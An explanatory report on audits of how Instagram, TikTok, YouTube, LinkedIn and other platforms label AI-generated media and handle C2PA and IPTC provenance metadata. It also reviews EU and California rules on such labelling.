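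Höltervennhoff and colleagues also held focus groups with 18 people. When asked how a platform might identify AI images, many participants named automatic detection, and only a few thought of metadata in the file. Some were surprised at how easily anyone can remove that metadata. The study didn't include a camera label, so it doesn't show whether viewers who learned to look for one would start to doubt real footage without it.

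## Tests of whether labels appear and metadata survives upload

Since platforms re-encode uploads, viewers can check a credential only if the platform signs a new manifest for the converted file or software finds a stored copy of the original. Copying the old manifest into the new file doesn't work, because a validator would report a mismatch, as it would for a tampered video.

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that a watermark can survive long enough to lead back to the stored copy. Young and colleagues prefer watermarks to fingerprints for this purpose, although they cite research in which attackers removed watermarks almost perfectly with little damage to the picture.

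*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that most upload paths strip credentials. A platform may still read the credential before stripping it, so tests may find a label on a video but no credential in the downloaded file.

### October 2025: one video, then 516 posts

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested whether labels appear and whether metadata survives upload. Its reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that the file's credential included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". They then posted it with default settings on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube.

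Of the eight platforms tested with a Sora clip, only YouTube disclosed anything. Its notice, "Altered or synthetic content", was in the expanded description and didn't mention AI. All eight platforms stripped the credential, and none let viewers inspect it. LinkedIn and TikTok had begun using Content Credentials seventeen months earlier, so both should have labeled the clip. But a single clip can't show how often a platform fails, and the problem may have been specific to files from Sora.

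Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, ran a much larger test of labels that autumn. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. TikTok labelled content from its in-app tool but none of the other AI videos in the test, although it had promised to recognise content from outside tools by its credentials.

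Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity and is a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. If so, a missing label doesn't prove that the platform failed to read the credential.

### March 2026: two places to record the same fact

For Indicator's second audit, Alexios Mantzarlis made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about 50% and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Whether a file got a label depended on the platform, the tool that made the file and the device used to upload it.

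According to IPTC, LinkedIn recognised everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta, which would explain its 67% score if each company's tools supplied about a third of the files. An AI image's chance of getting a label on LinkedIn therefore depended on which company's tool made it, and wasn't two in three for every image. In March, LinkedIn would almost certainly have labelled an OpenAI image but not a Meta one.

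Meta's images contained a notice that AI had made them, but not in a form that LinkedIn reads. OpenAI and Google put this notice, called the digital source type, inside a signed C2PA manifest. Meta put it in an unsigned IPTC metadata field elsewhere in the file. LinkedIn apparently checks only for the manifest, while Instagram apparently checks only the IPTC field. TikTok and YouTube also did not label Meta's images.

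A platform that supports C2PA can still fail to label some content, because OpenAI and Google use different versions of the standard. Pinterest could read OpenAI's simpler manifests but not Google's more complex ones. YouTube labelled all the OpenAI content but only about 50% of the content overall, which suggests that it missed much of the content from Google, its parent company.

IPTC recommends that AI tools write the notice in both places. This would be an easy improvement, although IPTC has an interest in the use of its own metadata. But anyone can edit an unsigned field. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, in which someone makes real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. A platform that trusted the IPTC field could be tricked into labelling a genuine video of a bridge collapse as AI-generated. A sensible compromise would be to use the field to prompt a label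 but tell viewers that the information is unsigned.

### September 2026: files from ten AI tools

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues tested a wider range of tools but far fewer files in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). On 21 September they asked ten AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools could make only one of the two, leaving 17 files, 15 of which contained a machine-readable sign of AI. The researchers posted them from an empty account on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and checked for automatic labels after 24 hours. They didn't test LinkedIn.

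The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. YouTube's total is lower because it received only videos. The results for TikTok and YouTube were:

| AI tool | Sign of AI in the file | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapCut | Content Credential | Labelled image and video | Labelled |
| Grok | Content Credential | Labelled image and video | Missed |
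| Gemini | Content Credential and invisible watermark | Labelled image and video | Labelled |
| Adobe Firefly | Content Credential | Labelled video, missed image | Labelled |
| OpenAI | Content Credential; invisible watermark in image only | Missed both | Missed |
| Runway (image only) | Content Credential and invisible watermark | Missed | Not applicable |
| Meta AI (image only) | IPTC metadata | Labelled | Not applicable |
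| HappyHorse (video only) | "AIGC" metadata tag | Labelled | Labelled |
| Kling AI | "AIGC" metadata tag | Labelled video, missed image | Missed |
| Luma | Visible watermark only | Missed both | Labelled |

In these tests, having a Content Credential made little difference to whether a file was labelled. TikTok labelled 7 of the 11 files that had one and 3 of the 6 that didn't. YouTube labelled 3 of the 5 files with a credential and 2 of the 3 without. The samples are too small to compare the two groups reliably, but an intact credential didn't guarantee a label on either platform.

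YouTube's label on the Luma video probably came from the detection system it introduced in May 2026, since the file had no machine-readable sign of AI. TikTok labelled Meta's image, although it had not recognised Meta's images in March. TikTok may have started to read IPTC metadata, or its own detection model may have identified this image.

The OpenAI video is harder to explain, because YouTube had labelled all OpenAI content in March. The researchers made their video in OpenAI's Playground, a site for developers, which may produce a manifest that YouTube handles differently. In October 2025, The Washington Post reported that the developer version of Sora added no credential, so the Playground's credentials were fairly new. The upload device could also have mattered, as it did in March, or YouTube may have needed more than 24 hours to add the label. One video is not enough to show whether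 any of these explanations is right or the result was an occasional error.

The September percentages are higher than those from March, but the tests used different tools and different mixes of files. TikTok's rise from about a third to 59% is probably a real improvement, since it had labelled no videos from outside tools in October 2025. YouTube's change from about 50% to 63% could easily be chance, because a different result for one video would change its September score by more than 12 points.

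### What the downloaded files contained

Before deleting their posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded what they could and checked the files again. Most of the original signs of AI were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's checking tools can detect. Google's tool looks for SynthID, the company's invisible watermark, so this supports the idea that a watermark can survive re-encoding when a manifest doesn't.

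TikTok was the only platform that consistently recorded its own AI labels in the downloaded files. The researchers found the labels in the metadata and could also read them with the public Content Credentials Verify tool. This goes further than TikTok's recent promise, which covered only AI content made on TikTok. Someone who downloads the labelled bridge video can now expect the file to show that TikTok identified it as AI-generated.

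TikTok's new manifest is useful, but it doesn't replace the original credential, which named the generator and was signed by the company behind it. The study doesn't report whether the new manifest refers to the original. TikTok's method also works only if TikTok has labelled the post. The OpenAI video was uploaded with a valid credential but got no label, so viewers who downloaded it probably received neither the original credential nor a new manifest.

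Some YouTube downloads contained C2PA data as well. The researchers had to download these posts through the creator's account because YouTube's ordinary interface had no download option for them, so a viewer couldn't have checked the same videos. For LinkedIn, the only evidence on downloads is the Sora clip from October 2025, which lost its credential.

### Deepfakes already in circulation

All four tests used files straight from the generator, but people who want to deceive others may strip the credential first. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also studied posts by other people. In late August 2026 they collected 10,722 public posts from the same four platforms, using 15 keywords on risky subjects (such as "war", "explosion" and "politician") and five about AI. They checked a random sample of 500 by eye.

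Among the 400 posts sampled using risk-related keywords, the researchers identified 43 deepfakes, meaning generated or manipulated images and videos that viewers could mistake for real ones. Only 14 (33%) had a platform's AI label. The study's abstract calls these labels "platform-applied", but on X and YouTube the researchers couldn't tell whether the platform or the creator had added a label. The platforms may therefore have labeled fewer than 33% of the deepfakes themselves.

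The researchers counted a post as generated or manipulated only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. The platform showed an AI label on five posts where they had found no such signs. Some platforms may be better than trained observers at spotting certain fakes, perhaps because they can read metadata that the observers can't see.

In the larger collection, every TikTok label was visible without a click, compared with 82% of YouTube's. TikTok had also made its automatic label more precise. By August 2026 it read "Contains AI-generated media", and tapping it on a phone could show whether AI had generated the post or only modified it, though some labels gave no such detail. That distinction would help a photographer who had used AI only to remove a lamp post.

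### How the companies and C2PA responded

Google told The Washington Post that Content Credentials were one part of its strategy and that "adoption will take time". LinkedIn declined to comment on the record, and TikTok didn't respond. Andrew Jenks, who chairs C2PA and co-wrote Microsoft's report on media integrity, said that users must have access to information about how content was made and that the industry "must continue evolving" its approaches.

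TikTok, Meta and Pinterest gave Indicator background information for its first audit but no comment on the record. They didn't dispute the results and described AI labelling as a work in progress. Google and LinkedIn didn't reply. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI asked companies to name any genuine technical obstacles so that others could help solve them, but the companies don't name any in their public replies.

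Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lack only the will. That is a little too harsh, because IPTC's own analysis attributes some of the failures to toolmakers using different formats and versions. But his criticism is fair when it comes to downloads, because TikTok has shown that a large video platform can write credentials into them.

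### What the law requires of platforms

The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates what happens before content reaches a platform. Article 50 requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way. It also requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose this visibly, unless they act in a purely personal capacity. These duties began on 2 August 2026, with four more months for systems already on the market. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues point out in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) that the article's requirements don't apply to platforms that only distribute AI content. Google therefore has to mark the videos its generators make, but Article 50 doesn't require YouTube to display or preserve anyone's marks.

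Since August 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required very large platforms, those with over 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce systemic risks. These include TikTok and YouTube. Article 35 lists "prominent markings" on deepfakes as one possible measure, along with an easy way for users to flag such content. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that this is an expectation rather than a direct obligation. Article 35 has no rule about metadata, but the European Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend that labels stay with content when people share it again.

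California's rules are much more specific. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) gives the text of the law as enacted in October 2025. The state rewrote the section on platforms before it took effect, in a second law that the governor approved on 30 September 2026. According to GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), which reproduces the new text, large platforms must do the following from 1 January 2027:

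- detect whether content has provenance data, the law's term for information about its origin and editing history;
- show users clearly whether such data and any digital signature exist, and name the AI system or camera that made or substantially altered the content;
- let users inspect the data on the platform, through a link or as a download;
- refrain from knowingly stripping the data or signature from content that people upload, distribute or download, as far as is technically feasible.

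The rules cover social media platforms with more than two million monthly users, so they apply to all three. TikTok will have to add the name of the AI system, which its label omits. LinkedIn's panel already shows the name, but only after a click. YouTube will have difficulty defending its camera label as "clearly and conspicuously available" if the label stays in the expanded description.

The effect on stripping is less certain. A platform might argue that it doesn't "knowingly" strip the manifest because the loss is a side effect of re-encoding, but that defence seems weak now that the tests have publicised the problem and C2PA provides a way to sign converted copies. TikTok's practice may also fall short if its new credential replaces the original instead of preserving it. Under AB 853, the penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

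California law may also force platforms to address the mismatch between C2PA and IPTC. Its duties cover data that follows "widely adopted specifications" from a standards body, and IPTC metadata arguably qualifies. LinkedIn might then have to recognise the Meta images it missed in March. Young and colleagues criticised this wording in the 2025 law because it could lead platforms to show large amounts of unsigned metadata that anyone can manipulate. The 2026 version requires an interface that "reliably indicates" what the data shows, but doesn't require platforms to distinguish signed data from unsigned data.

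AB 853 also applies to cameras and phones first produced for sale in California from 2028. Their makers must embed the device's name and the time of recording by default, where technically feasible. If makers use Content Credentials for this, far more footage could qualify for YouTube's camera label.
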